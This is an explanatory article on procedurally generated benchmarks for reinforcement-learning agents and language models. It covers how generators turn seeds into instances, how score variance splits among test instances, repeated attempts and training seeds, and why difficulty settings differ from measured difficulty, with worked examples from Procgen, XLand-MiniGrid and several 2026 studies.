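# Calibrating difficulty in procedurally generated benchmarks: separating an agent's capability from the luck of the seed

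## Generators, seeds and what a benchmark score estimates

A procedurally generated benchmark is a test for artificial agents in which a computer program builds every test environment from a random number. The agent may be a neural network that learned by trial and error for reward (reinforcement learning), or a language model that plays games or solves puzzles in text. Its score depends on both its capability and which environments it happened to get. For example, the same agent will look better if it gets mostly short mazes than if it gets mostly long ones. Designers try to limit this effect of luck by giving environments a known difficulty and by choosing carefully which ones to test on. To do either, they need to understand clearly how the program works and what the score is meant to measure.

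### From a seed to an instance

A *generator* is a program that computes a function x = G(θ, s), where θ is the settings a designer chooses, such as the size of a maze, and s is a whole number called the *instance seed*. The output x is one environment, called an *instance*, which games researchers usually call a level or a map. The seed starts a stream of pseudorandom numbers that determine every detail the settings leave open, so the same settings and seed always give the same instance.

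Take a 3-by-3 grid of cells with a wall between every pair of neighbours, twelve walls in all. The seed determines a shuffled order of the twelve. The program goes down the list and removes a wall if no path yet joins the cells on its two sides; otherwise the wall stays. After eight removals exactly one route connects any two cells, and four walls remain. Two more draws from the same stream pick a start cell and a different goal cell. (This is Kruskal's algorithm with a random ordering, and several of the benchmarks below use it.)

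This toy grid allows 192 wall layouts and 72 choices of start and goal, so only 13,824 distinct instances exist. A million seeds will therefore produce the same mazes repeatedly, and a maze from an unused seed may be identical to one the agent trained on. A 5 by 5 grid has more than 300 billion instances, which makes such repeats much less of a concern. Shuffling the walls also makes some of the 192 layouts more likely than others, so even uniformly drawn seeds produce an uneven distribution of mazes.

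Generators for language models have the same form but take more inputs. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Its generator takes one of twelve tasks, one of fifteen structural configurations, two settings for how to rank competing arguments, and a seed. It builds a candidate problem, checks that the problem contains the reasoning pattern the task needs, and uses a symbolic engine to compute the logical facts used in scoring. It discards candidates that fail. This filter is part of the generator because it changes which instances come out. The team froze 1,440 accepted instances, two for each combination of settings, so that every model faces the same problems, but the generator can still make new ones.

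### Why fixed games gave way to generated ones

For years the standard test in reinforcement learning was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games. In almost all of them, the agent starts in the same state and a given sequence of actions always has the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) showed how this can be exploited by the Brute, an algorithm that records the action sequences it has tried and replays the best one. In the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a well-known deep learning method. When the researchers made the emulator repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the Brute's average fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. The Brute did poorly in some games even without the repeated actions (it scored 1.1 points in Freeway, against DQN's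 32.2), but in an earlier test it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Randomly repeating actions disrupts a memorised sequence, but the agent still trains and tests on one game world. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the world. In their game, CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, and one of 2³² seeds determines each level. They trained nine agents, eight on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and one on an unlimited supply, and tested all of them on unseen levels. With 100 training levels, a small network collected the coin in 99.45% of episodes on those levels and 66.79% on new ones, the highest training score of the nine agents and the lowest test score. With unlimited training levels, it collected the coin in 90.87% of training episodes and 90.04%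 of test episodes.

Justesen, Torrado and colleagues (2018) found that agents trained on generated levels can still overfit to the kind of level a particular generator tends to make (*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*).

Language models bring a further difficulty because they have read about the games beforehand. In *OmniGameArena* (2026), researchers gave a model screenshots from existing game benchmarks, and it could often name the game and describe the rules from memory. New seeds don't change the rules, so the researchers built new games. Generation does help against memorised answers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) supplies more than 100 generators of text problems, partly because models quickly memorise fixed datasets. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) predicts that tests for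 agents that operate desktop software will also move to generation, with file names, screen layouts and data values that vary from test to test. How much this helps will depend on what varies. The design rules in *TRACE* (2026), a method for training language agents, require different seeds to give "meaningfully different scenarios (not just parameter swaps)", which a test that changed only the file names would not do.

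### Procgen and its split

Most of the evidence on seeds and scores in reinforcement learning comes from Procgen, the successor to CoinRun. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced its sixteen games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The games all have the same 15 actions and produce colour images of 64 by 64 pixels.

| Game | What the agent must do | What the seed fixes, besides graphics |
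|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Run and jump to a coin | Platform sections, crates, obstacles |
| StarPilot | Shoot and dodge in a side-scrolling flight | Types and timing of enemies and obstacles |
| CaveFlyer | Steer a ship through caves to a friendly ship | Caves, enemies, targets, goal |
| Dodgeball | Hit all enemies with balls, never touch a wall | Rooms, number and placing of enemies |
| FruitBot | Pass through gaps in walls, collect only fruit | Barriers, gaps, objects, gates |
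| Chaser | Collect every orb in a maze, avoid enemies | Maze, bonus stars, enemy positions |
| Miner | Dig out diamonds under falling boulders, then leave | Boulders, diamonds, exit |
| Jumper | Find a carrot with the help of a compass | Terrain, spikes |
| Leaper | Cross a road and a river | Number of lanes, timing of cars and logs |
| Maze | Find the cheese | Maze layout, from 3×3 to 25×25 |
| BigFish | Eat smaller fish, avoid larger ones | Timing and position of all fish |
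| Heist | Collect keys, open locks, take the gem | Maze, locks, keys |
| Climber | Climb platforms and collect stars | Platforms, stars, monsters |
| Plunder | Sink enemy ships, spare friendly ones | Ship types, timing, positions, obstacles |
| Ninja | Cross narrow ledges past bombs | Ledges, bombs |
| Bossfight | Dodge and destroy a large starship | Its health, rounds and attacks; meteors for cover |

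To show what the generators add, the Procgen team also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in Atari. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, which gave "an illusion of meaningful progress". The team then shuffled the levels at test time and found that the agents had learned almost nothing general about the games.

Two numbers define a training set in Procgen. According to the documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement-learning library, *start_level* is the lowest seed and *num_levels* is the number of different levels the program may produce, with zero meaning no limit. The recommended protocol is to train on 500 levels (200 in the easier of two settings) and test on the full distribution. The full distribution includes the training levels, but with the 2³² seeds of the original CoinRun, a random test level has about one chance in 21 million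 of being one of 200 training levels.

Other researchers separate training and test levels differently. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure*, trains on 200 levels and tests on a fixed block of 100 starting at level 1000. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, describe a competition that tested on 1,000 random levels per game and added four games that no competitor had seen. The organisers ran each team's training code afresh on those four games, which therefore tested the learning method, whereas held-out levels test a particular trained agent.

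### What the score estimates

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the definition that most of this work uses, explicitly or not. They write c for the "context", meaning whatever identifies an instance, be it a seed or a list of parameters. The context stays fixed while an episode lasts. Let R(π, c) be the total reward that an agent with decision rule π can expect on instance c, and let p(c) be the probability of drawing that instance. The agent's performance is then

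J(π) = E[R(π, c)], with c drawn from p(c).

Nobody can run an agent on every instance, so a benchmark reports the average score over a sample, which estimates J. In Procgen's generalisation test, p is uniform over the chosen training seeds during training and over all seeds at test.

The formula gives a definite score only once p, the distribution of mazes the generator produces, is specified. Suppose an agent solves every maze up to 13 cells on a side and none larger. If the generator picks whole-number side lengths uniformly from 3 to 25, the agent scores 48%. The same agent scores 100% if the range is 3 to 13, and zero if it is 14 to 25. All three scores are correct because each measures ability over a different population of mazes. A single figure for "maze-solving ability" therefore applies only to a stated population, and changing the generator can change the ability being measured.

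Defining p through seeds is easy but not very informative. *All seeds, equally likely* fully specifies Procgen's test distribution, but you can't tell from it how many mazes are long or how many caves are crowded. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) calls Procgen's level generation "both uncontrollable and unobservable" because experimenters can only choose a seed. Kirk and colleagues object to purely procedural benchmarks on similar grounds and recommend combining procedural generation with factors the experimenter can set directly.

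Some published scores estimate something other than J. The Procgen competition ran each finalist three times and kept the best result, which favours the more erratic of two methods with the same average. Sometimes no wider population matters. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the aim is to know exactly those questions. Wang argues that most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability, so the uncertainty from having drawn these questions rather than others has to be included.

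### Four sources of luck and one overloaded word

A score on held-out instances depends on four separate random draws. The first is the choice of *test instances*. The second is the choice of *training instances*, which may be helpful or unhelpful to learn from. The third is the *training seed*, which fixes the network's initial weights and the random events of training. The fourth is *evaluation noise*, the variation when the same trained agent replays the same instance. Procgen's games are deterministic once a level exists, so their evaluation noise comes from the agent, which typically samples its actions from a probability distribution. Keshari examined twelve Procgen codebases, eleven of which include a held-out test, and found that all eleven sample actions this way for policy-gradient agents, the usual kind.

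An evaluator cannot resample any part of a finished language model's training, which leaves only the test instances and the evaluation noise. Wang calls these data noise and prediction noise. The sizes of the four sources vary between benchmarks, and repeating the evaluation over one source does not reduce the noise from the others. For example, replaying the same ten mazes fifty times gives a precise score for those mazes but does not show how much the score would change with different ones.

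The literature uses "seed" for several of these. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, vary the number of "training seeds", meaning the starting conditions an agent practises on. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* uses "3 training seeds" to mean three training runs. The Procgen paper uses both senses. Its "level seed" builds a level, while its results "across 4 seeds" come from four runs. Software interfaces add another sense. In Gymnasium, a common toolkit for such environments, one seed resets the environment and a separate one governs the random sampling of actions.

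This affects how one reads an error bar. For the main CoinRun result, Cobbe and colleagues trained five times and generated new training levels each time, so the spread over "5 seeds" reflects luck in both the training levels and the training seed. When they compared network designs on 500 levels, they kept the same training set, so the spread, also labelled "seeds", leaves out variation from the draw of levels. By default, Procgen selects evaluation levels with an unseeded random draw, so, as Keshari points out, a second evaluation of the same agent uses different levels unless the user fixes the selection.

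### Hard instances and unlucky ones

An agent can score low on an instance because the instance is *hard*, in which case a more skilful agent would do better, or because the agent was *unlucky*, in which case no amount of skill would have helped. A long maze with many dead ends is hard. Luck matters when an agent must choose between two identical corridors and has time to explore only one, while the seed has placed the goal out of sight at the end of one of them. An agent that always turns left will solve every left-hand instance and fail every right-hand one, but this is habit rather than skill, and no agent can beat 50% over both kinds together. Bad luck can therefore be detected only across the set of instances that look the same to the agent when it has to choose.

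Actual benchmarks contain milder versions of this. In RandomMazes, a companion to CoinRun, the agent sees only a 9-by-9 patch around itself, so even an excellent agent will sometimes take the wrong branch first. It still usually reaches the goal within the 500-step limit, since agents trained on unlimited mazes solved 99.36% of new ones. Luck can also raise a score. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) notes that a random layout sometimes puts the agent right beside the object it has to find. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) describes starting positions lucky enough to give a character a very high score, and its generators exclude the opposite extreme, in which a character starts trapped in a corner.

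The distinction between unlucky and hard instances matters for *calibration*, which here means setting or measuring the difficulty of instances so that a score has a known meaning. Removing unlucky instances makes a test more precise with little downside, but removing hard ones makes it a test of something easier. The word has a separate, more familiar meaning in forecasting, where a forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. That kind of calibration is a property of an agent's stated confidence, whereas difficulty calibration is a property of the test. Giving a generator numbered levels does not by itself calibrate their difficulty. Deveci and colleagues, for example, write that their fifteen configurations represent "increasing structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty".

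## How much of a score comes from the draw of instances

Suppose an agent solves 60% of twenty generated mazes. Testing the same agent on twenty other mazes from the same generator could easily give 50% or 70%. A formula gives the expected size of such differences and separates the error that more attempts at each maze can reduce from the error that only more mazes can reduce.

### The variance of a mean score

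A trained agent has a true success rate q on each instance, which is the share of attempts it would win if it could play that instance forever. The evaluator draws K instances at random, lets the agent attempt each one J times, and averages the scores. Each attempt scores 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, which equals q for that instance plus a luck term that averages zero over repeated attempts at the same instance.

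Averaging the J attempts on one instance gives q plus the average of J luck terms. The values of q differ between instances, and their variance is the between-instance variance, σ_B². The averaged luck has variance σ_W²/J, where the within-instance variance σ_W² is the mean of q(1 − q) over all the generator's instances. Since luck averages zero whichever instance comes up, the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add. The final score is the mean of K independent instance averages, which divides the variance by K:

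Var(score) = (σ_B² + σ_W²/J) / K

Miller (2024) derives the same formula for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Raising K shrinks both terms, but raising J shrinks only the second, so the variance cannot fall below σ_B²/K however many attempts are made.

For example, suppose half the instances are easy for the agent, with a success rate of 0.9, and half are hard, with a success rate of 0.3. The mean is 0.6. Every instance lies 0.3 away from that mean, so σ_B² = 0.09. The within-instance variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15. The standard error (the square root of the variance, and the typical size of the error) depends on how the evaluator divides up the attempts:

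| Instances | Attempts on each | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.0 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 7.7 points |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 6.7 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10.2 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 points |

The 6.7 points that remain come entirely from how many easy instances turn up. With twelve easy and eight hard, the agent's expected score is 66%; with eight easy and twelve hard it is 54%. About half of all draws of twenty are at least that lopsided. (Fixing the draw at ten of each would remove this error, which is the idea behind stratified sampling.)

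For pass/fail scores, σ_B² and σ_W² add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the mean, so the standard error with one attempt per instance depends only on the mean and on K. The spread in difficulty determines how much of that error repeated attempts can remove. If every instance had a success rate of exactly 0.6, twenty single attempts would have a standard error of 11 points, and repeats could bring it toward zero. If the agent always solved 60% of the instances and never solved the rest, the standard error would also be 11 points, but repeats would not reduce it.

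### Attempts or instances

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) use the formula in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* to decide how to divide a fixed number of attempts among tasks. If K × J is fixed, the luck term stays the same however the evaluator divides the attempts, so the best plan is to use as many different tasks as possible and attempt each once. This is easier in a procedural benchmark because a generator, unlike a fixed dataset, rarely runs out of tasks.

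They illustrate this with 400 attempts and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Running 100 tasks four times each then gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks forty times each. They call a ratio of five typical, but it is higher than any they measured on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. Differences between GAIA questions accounted for 30% to 77% of the variance, which means ratios from about 0.4 to 3.4. The advice still holds at the lowest of these ratios, where using 100 tasks instead of ten cuts the standard error by 61%.

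The GAIA results show how much error can remain after many attempts at the same questions. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-5 with web search succeeded in 44.2% of attempts, and differences between questions made up 63% of the variance. If those questions are a random sample from a larger population, one attempt at each gives a standard error of about 9.7 points. Mustahsan and colleagues made 64 attempts at each, which lowers the standard error to about 7.8 points.

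Treating all K × J attempts as independent observations is a common mistake that makes such results look far more precise than they are. With twenty instances from the toy generator and fifty attempts at each, this gives a standard error of 1.5 points, when the true figure is 6.8. Mustahsan and colleagues give the pooled formula for confidence intervals, although their later decomposition of the variance contradicts it. Miller warns against pooling, and against the related error of treating questions about the same source text as independent. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The same caution applies to a generated environment in which one instance yields many graded answers.

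Making an agent deterministic doesn't help either. Suppose each toy instance depends on a single decision and the agent always picks the option it was more likely to choose. It will solve every easy instance and fail every hard one. Repeated runs on the same instances will give identical results, but with twenty instances the standard error is still 11 points, and further attempts can't reduce it. The mean has also moved from 60% to 50%. Miller gives similar examples and advises against lowering a language model's temperature, the setting that governs how randomly it picks words, just to reduce noise.

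### What reruns on fixed tasks leave out

Many papers report the variation between reruns as the uncertainty of the score, because reruns are easy. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, includes three runs of one model with different random seeds. The standard deviation was below half a point on all five tasks measured. The paper cautions that these runs reuse the same items and so leave out the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of items.

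Agents that work through many steps vary more between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times in each of twelve configurations on the same 500 software problems. Within a configuration, the gap between the best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported gain of two or three points from single runs could be noise. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the runs repeatable. For one agent, the standard deviation was still 1.0 point, and the average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

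Every run used the same 500 tasks, but these figures still allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of tasks would matter. A model called DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in one configuration, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The total standard error for one attempt at 500 pass/fail tasks with that score is 2.1 points, so run-to-run noise accounts for about half the variance and the choice of tasks for the other half. For Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the choice of tasks accounts for about three quarters. In both cases, the spread between reruns would substantially understate the uncertainty about performance on software problems of this kind, as opposed to just these 500.

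### Adding the training seed

When researchers compare learning methods, they train several agents per method, and each training seed produces a different agent. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests and ratings, handles several sources of variation at once. Its main design is *crossed*, meaning that every agent plays every map. The result for training seed s on map m in evaluation r is then

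y = μ + a_s + b_m + (ab)_sm + e_smr

Here a_s is how much better or worse than average the agent trained with seed s is, and b_m is how much easier or harder map m is for all agents. The interaction (ab)_sm covers maps that suit one trained agent more than another, and the last term is evaluation noise. For a single trained agent, the between-instance variance in the earlier formula is the map variance plus the interaction variance.

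With n_s training seeds, n_m maps and n_r evaluations, the variance of a method's mean score is

σ²_seed/n_s + σ²_map/n_m + σ²_seed×map/(n_s n_m) + σ²_noise/(n_s n_m n_r)

Each kind of repetition reduces only the variance terms that are divided by its count. Training a thousand agents does not reduce the map term, σ²_map/n_m, just as unlimited attempts did not reduce σ_B²/K. If two methods play the same maps and the claim is only about those maps, the map term drops out of the comparison, which is one reason to use paired evaluation.

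Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, applied this model to XLand-MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. The generator places walls, an agent, a red ball and a green key on a 7-by-7 grid. The agent sees only a 5-by-5 patch in front of it and has 32 steps to pick up the ball. The study compared two neural networks, an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next, and an MLP, which has no memory of earlier steps. Reveron-Fonseca trained each with the same 30 seeds, making 60 runs, and tested every trained network on 64 maps it had not trained on. Three further evaluations with the weights unchanged measured the evaluation noise.

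The LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of test episodes and the MLP in 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 points (95% confidence interval 20.8 to 29.5). The LSTM was ahead with 29 of the 30 seeds and tied with the other.

The last column below gives each source's share of the uncertainty in the MLP's mean score, calculated from the MLP's variances. These shares apply when the claim is about new maps and each network plays each map once.

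| Source | Variance per episode | Divided by | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 0.0032 | 30 | 7% |
| Map | 0.0911 | 64 | 89% |
| Seed × map | 0.0184 | 1,920 | under 1% |
| Evaluation noise | 0.1313 | 1,920 | 4% |

The map accounts for most of the final uncertainty. Evaluation noise has a larger variance per episode, but it averages out over 1,920 episodes, while the map variance averages out over only 64 maps. Reveron-Fonseca calls the map the largest single component, which is true of the raw variances only if evaluation noise is excluded.

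The MLP's score of 58.9% is accurate to within about 3 points at 95% confidence for these 64 maps, but only to within about 8 for the generator's maps in general. Getting within 5 points for the generator's maps would take at least 140 test maps, however many networks the researcher trained. The gap between the networks also varies from map to map, so estimating it to within 5 points takes 21 training seeds for the 64 test maps but 178 for new ones. Adding test maps would take far less computation than training 157 more pairs of networks.

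### How many training seeds

The number of training seeds a comparison needs depends heavily on what it measures. Reveron-Fonseca calculated how many paired seeds would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between the two networks on the fixed test maps, with one evaluation per run:

| Measure | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final test success | 43 | 11 | 3 |
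| Average success over training | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| "Task acquired", yes or no | 369 | 93 | 24 |

Average success over training needs the fewest seeds because it combines 21 evaluations, but it mixes how fast an agent learns with how good it becomes. The yes/no verdict needs the most. It counts a task as acquired once an agent reaches about 75% success at two checkpoints in a row, with one attempt at each of 32 validation maps per checkpoint. A score from so few episodes can easily fall on either side of the threshold by chance. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the same saved networks, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in this verdict, so extra evaluations help. Running three per checkpoint instead of one cuts the seeds needed to detect a 10-point gap from 93 to 46. For final test success, this cuts them only from 11 to 9.

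*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) recounts that Henderson and colleagues warned in 2018 that variation between training runs made reported improvements in deep reinforcement learning hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that comparisons based on a few runs were unreliable, and recommended reporting interval estimates and averages that resist outliers. Recommendations for particular benchmarks often call for about five runs. For example, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) advises users of MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, to report the median of at least five training runs.

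A larger measurement supports five seeds as a rough minimum. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight simulated robot tasks. On average, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean in either direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, then narrowed slowly. With ten seeds, it still extended about 30% of the mean on the hardest tasks, compared with 5% on the easiest. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that a result is stable.

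### What the memory gap turned out to be

Reveron-Fonseca's 25-point gap was clearly not luck, but memory did not necessarily cause it. The LSTM was about four times the size of the MLP and could also track how many steps had passed. The step count matters in this task because episodes end after 32 steps and the reward for finding the ball shrinks with every step.

To separate these explanations, Reveron-Fonseca trained further networks, for longer, and tested them on another 64 maps that no network had seen:

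| Network | Success on the new maps |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.0% |
| LSTM with its memory erased at every step | 67.0% |
| The same, given the time step | 91.5% |
| Small MLP | 61.9% |
| Small MLP, given the time step | 90.7% |
| MLP of the LSTM's size | 65.1% |
| The same, given the time step | 91.7% |

The LSTM outscored the small MLP by 34 points on the ten seeds they shared. Giving a memoryless network the time step almost closed this gap. Reveron-Fonseca attributes 9% of the gap to network size, 78% to having the time step, and 13% to whatever else the LSTM does. The time step could also be read from the LSTM's internal state, so the LSTM had evidently learned to count steps.

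Under the plan written before these runs, the memory explanation would pass only if the LSTM led the large MLP with the time step by 15 points, but it led by 3.3. Some of the other comparisons, including those that gave the time step to the memory-erased LSTM and the small MLP, came later and are exploratory. The result covers one task and one learning algorithm, and the published intervals reflect variation between training seeds but not between maps. Still, adding a single input made differences of 24 to 29 points, which are too large for those caveats to overturn. A variance analysis can show that a gap is real, but controls like these are needed to identify which ability produces it.

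### A benchmark where the seed hardly seemed to matter

In some benchmarks, the draw of instances seems to affect scores little. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generate conversations in which new facts may overturn an earlier conclusion, and ask a language model after each fact whether the conclusion still holds. They generated the easy setting of the test 20 times with different instance seeds, each time with 30 conversations for each of two kinds of reasoning, and ran eight models on every version. The *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between the 16 combinations of model and reasoning type, was 0.949. That leaves about 5% for differences between draws.

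The figure is sound, but it depends as much on which models took the test as on the generator. Average scores ranged from 46.7% to 93.2%, with a standard deviation of about 14 points across the 16 combinations. The standard deviation between draws was about 3.3 points, ranging from 2.4 to 5.4 for individual combinations. That is small compared with the gap between a weak model and a strong one, but not compared with the gap between two strong models. On one of the reasoning types, six of the eight models averaged between 86.7% and 93.2%. Repeating the calculation for those six, from the published averages and standard deviations, gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.3. If each model took a different draw, their order would often change with the seed.

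Pooling the two kinds of reasoning also raises the figure somewhat. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) points out that if one task is easier than another, a pooled analysis counts the difference between tasks as a difference between the systems under test. The paper therefore subtracts each task's average before the analysis. Doing the same for DERELAB lowers the figure only from 0.949 to about 0.93, so most of the high value comes from the wide range of models.

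Mustahsan and colleagues also use the term "intraclass correlation", but for the share of one agent's variance that comes from differences between questions. They read a high value as a sign of a consistent agent. It also means that most of the error in that agent's score comes from the choice of questions, and repeated attempts on the same questions cannot reduce that error. In DERELAB, a high value means nearly the opposite, that the draw matters little compared with the differences between models.

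*EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also reports limited variation between seeds. An agent plays a game and then answers roughly 80 questions on what happened. In Crafter, a survival game with generated maps, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 4.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.2 points for the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B. Calling this variation limited is fair when comparing these two models, whose averages over five maps differ by 8.6 points, but a single map would be unreliable for separating models with closer scores.

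### What decides the size of the effect

For pass/fail scores, drawing K instances adds a standard error of at most 0.5/√K, which is 11 percentage points for 20 instances, 5 for 100 and 1.6 for 1,000. The size of this error depends on how much the agent's success rate varies between instances. It is small if the agent solves nearly all or almost none of them, and largest when the agent reliably solves about half and reliably fails the rest. The error therefore depends on both the agent and the generator, and can grow or shrink as agents improve. This limit doesn't apply to games that award points without a maximum, where a few levels that award very many points can dominate the average.

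DERELAB's design keeps the effect small. It used a single difficulty setting, and each draw of 30 conversations contained many graded answers, roughly 380 for one kind of reasoning and 130 for the other, judging by the averages in the main test set. Scores generally varied more between draws with fewer answers. Extra answers from the same conversation reduce this variation only to the extent that they are independent of one another, whereas a new conversation adds a new problem.

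When two agents play the same instances and find the same ones hard, most of the luck of the draw cancels out of the comparison. Wang found that language models agree enough about which questions are hard that, in paired comparisons, the randomness of their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Repeated attempts at each question are then worthwhile. When agents play separate draws, the luck doesn't cancel. Even with shared levels, the p-value of one Procgen comparison in Keshari ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across three draws.

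A language-model agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. When a benchmark is used to rank models, having too few scaffolds can limit reliability more than having too few instances or attempts. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied generalizability theory to 22 agent benchmarks, measuring reliability from 0 to 1 as the share of variance that reflects lasting differences between whatever is being ranked. Rankings of complete agents scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because some models do better with one scaffold and some with another, and most of the benchmarks included only two or three. Even infinitely many tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10. For ranking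 models across varied work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

A small pilot can show which source of variance dominates before the main test. The evaluator runs the agent several times on each pilot instance, and the variance between repeats gives the within-instance variance σ_W². The instance averages still contain some of this luck, so the evaluator subtracts σ_W²/J from their variance to get the between-instance variance σ_B². In the toy example, with five attempts per instance, the averages have a variance of 0.12, of which 0.03 is luck within instances, so σ_B² is 0.09. One attempt per instance is not enough to separate the two variances. Reveron-Fonseca recommends a pilot with repeated attempts for choosing the numbers of seeds, maps and evaluations, though its estimates can be rough. Even with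 30 training seeds, the confidence interval for the true variation between seeds in the "acquired" verdict included zero.

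## Difficulty parameters and why they are not difficulty

Generators usually have settings meant to make instances harder or easier, such as the size of a maze. Such a setting, called a *difficulty parameter*, changes the range of instances the generator can produce. *Instance difficulty* is how hard a particular instance is, which depends on both the setting and the seed.

The toy maze generator shows how loosely maze size and difficulty can be connected. If exactly one route joins any two cells, a maze with N cells has N − 1 openings between neighbours. The start and goal can occupy any of N(N − 1)/2 pairs of cells, so they are one step apart with probability 2/N. This is 22% for a 3-by-3 maze and 8% for a 5-by-5 maze. An agent can therefore finish about one in twelve of the larger mazes in one step, while the longest routes in the smaller mazes take eight steps.

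### The usual controls

Six kinds of parameter recur across benchmarks. Most of the examples below come from REASONING GYM, a library of text-problem generators by Stojanovski and colleagues, and the rest from RandomMazes, the companion to CoinRun.

| Parameter | How it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Fixes the grid that the generator then fills at random | Mazes 5 to 10 cells on a side, or 25 to 50 |
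| Obstacle density | Sets the chance that each cell is blocked | 40% in shortest-path grids |
| Number of objects or rules | Sets how many items the generator draws | Two or three people in puzzles about liars |
| Solution length | Sets how far the generator scrambles a solved puzzle, or which candidates it keeps | 3 to 10 scrambling turns of a Rubik's cube, or 25 to 50 |
| Visibility | Limits what the agent sees of the finished instance | A 9-by-9 patch in RandomMazes |
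| Time limit | Ends the attempt | 500 steps in RandomMazes |

The first four controls in the table change how likely the generator is to produce each instance. Visibility and the time limit don't change the instance, so an evaluator can tighten them and retest an agent on the same mazes. The time limit is also the only control whose effect is certain to go in one direction. If the agent doesn't know the limit and reaching the goal ends the attempt, extra time can never turn a success into a failure.

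### Procgen's easy and hard settings

Cobbe and colleagues set the difficulty of Procgen's games so that baseline agents, trained with a standard algorithm called PPO, would "make significant progress" over 200 million steps of training. They call that length arbitrary, but it follows the practice in Atari research. Each game also has an easy setting that needs about an eighth of the computation. Its recommended 25 million steps take roughly 3 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 24 hours for 200 million.

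This kind of calibration concerns how fast an agent learns, and neither setting aims at a particular success rate. An agent that has made significant progress might finish 40% of the levels or 90%. Cobbe and colleagues also point out that "easy" and "hard" describe the distribution of levels, and that the difficulty of individual levels "has high variance" under both. In Maze, for example, the seed determines the size as well as the layout.

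The calibration also depends on the agent, since games that are equally difficult for one agent can differ greatly in difficulty for another. The team tried to make the sixteen games similarly difficult so that a few would not dominate the average score. But a smaller neural network that researchers often use for Atari games almost completely failed to learn. Rainbow, another well-known algorithm, was less consistent than PPO across the games but clearly better in several.

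### Controls that run backwards

Adding objects to an instance can make it easier. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a grid world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent must create some patterns and remove others, preferably without disrupting the rest of the board. The generator can make the patterns denser and more complex, which generally makes the task harder because it is difficult to change one pattern without disturbing others nearby. Walls and crates can have the opposite effect. A fence of regularly spaced walls protects a region from outside disturbance, and the agent can push crates into place to contain runaway growth.

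Wainwright and Eckersley also expected that some added constraints would help learning agents in ways human players would not notice. These observations come from designing the game. Wainwright and Eckersley had not yet measured how hard the levels were, and they left measured difficulty settings to a future release.

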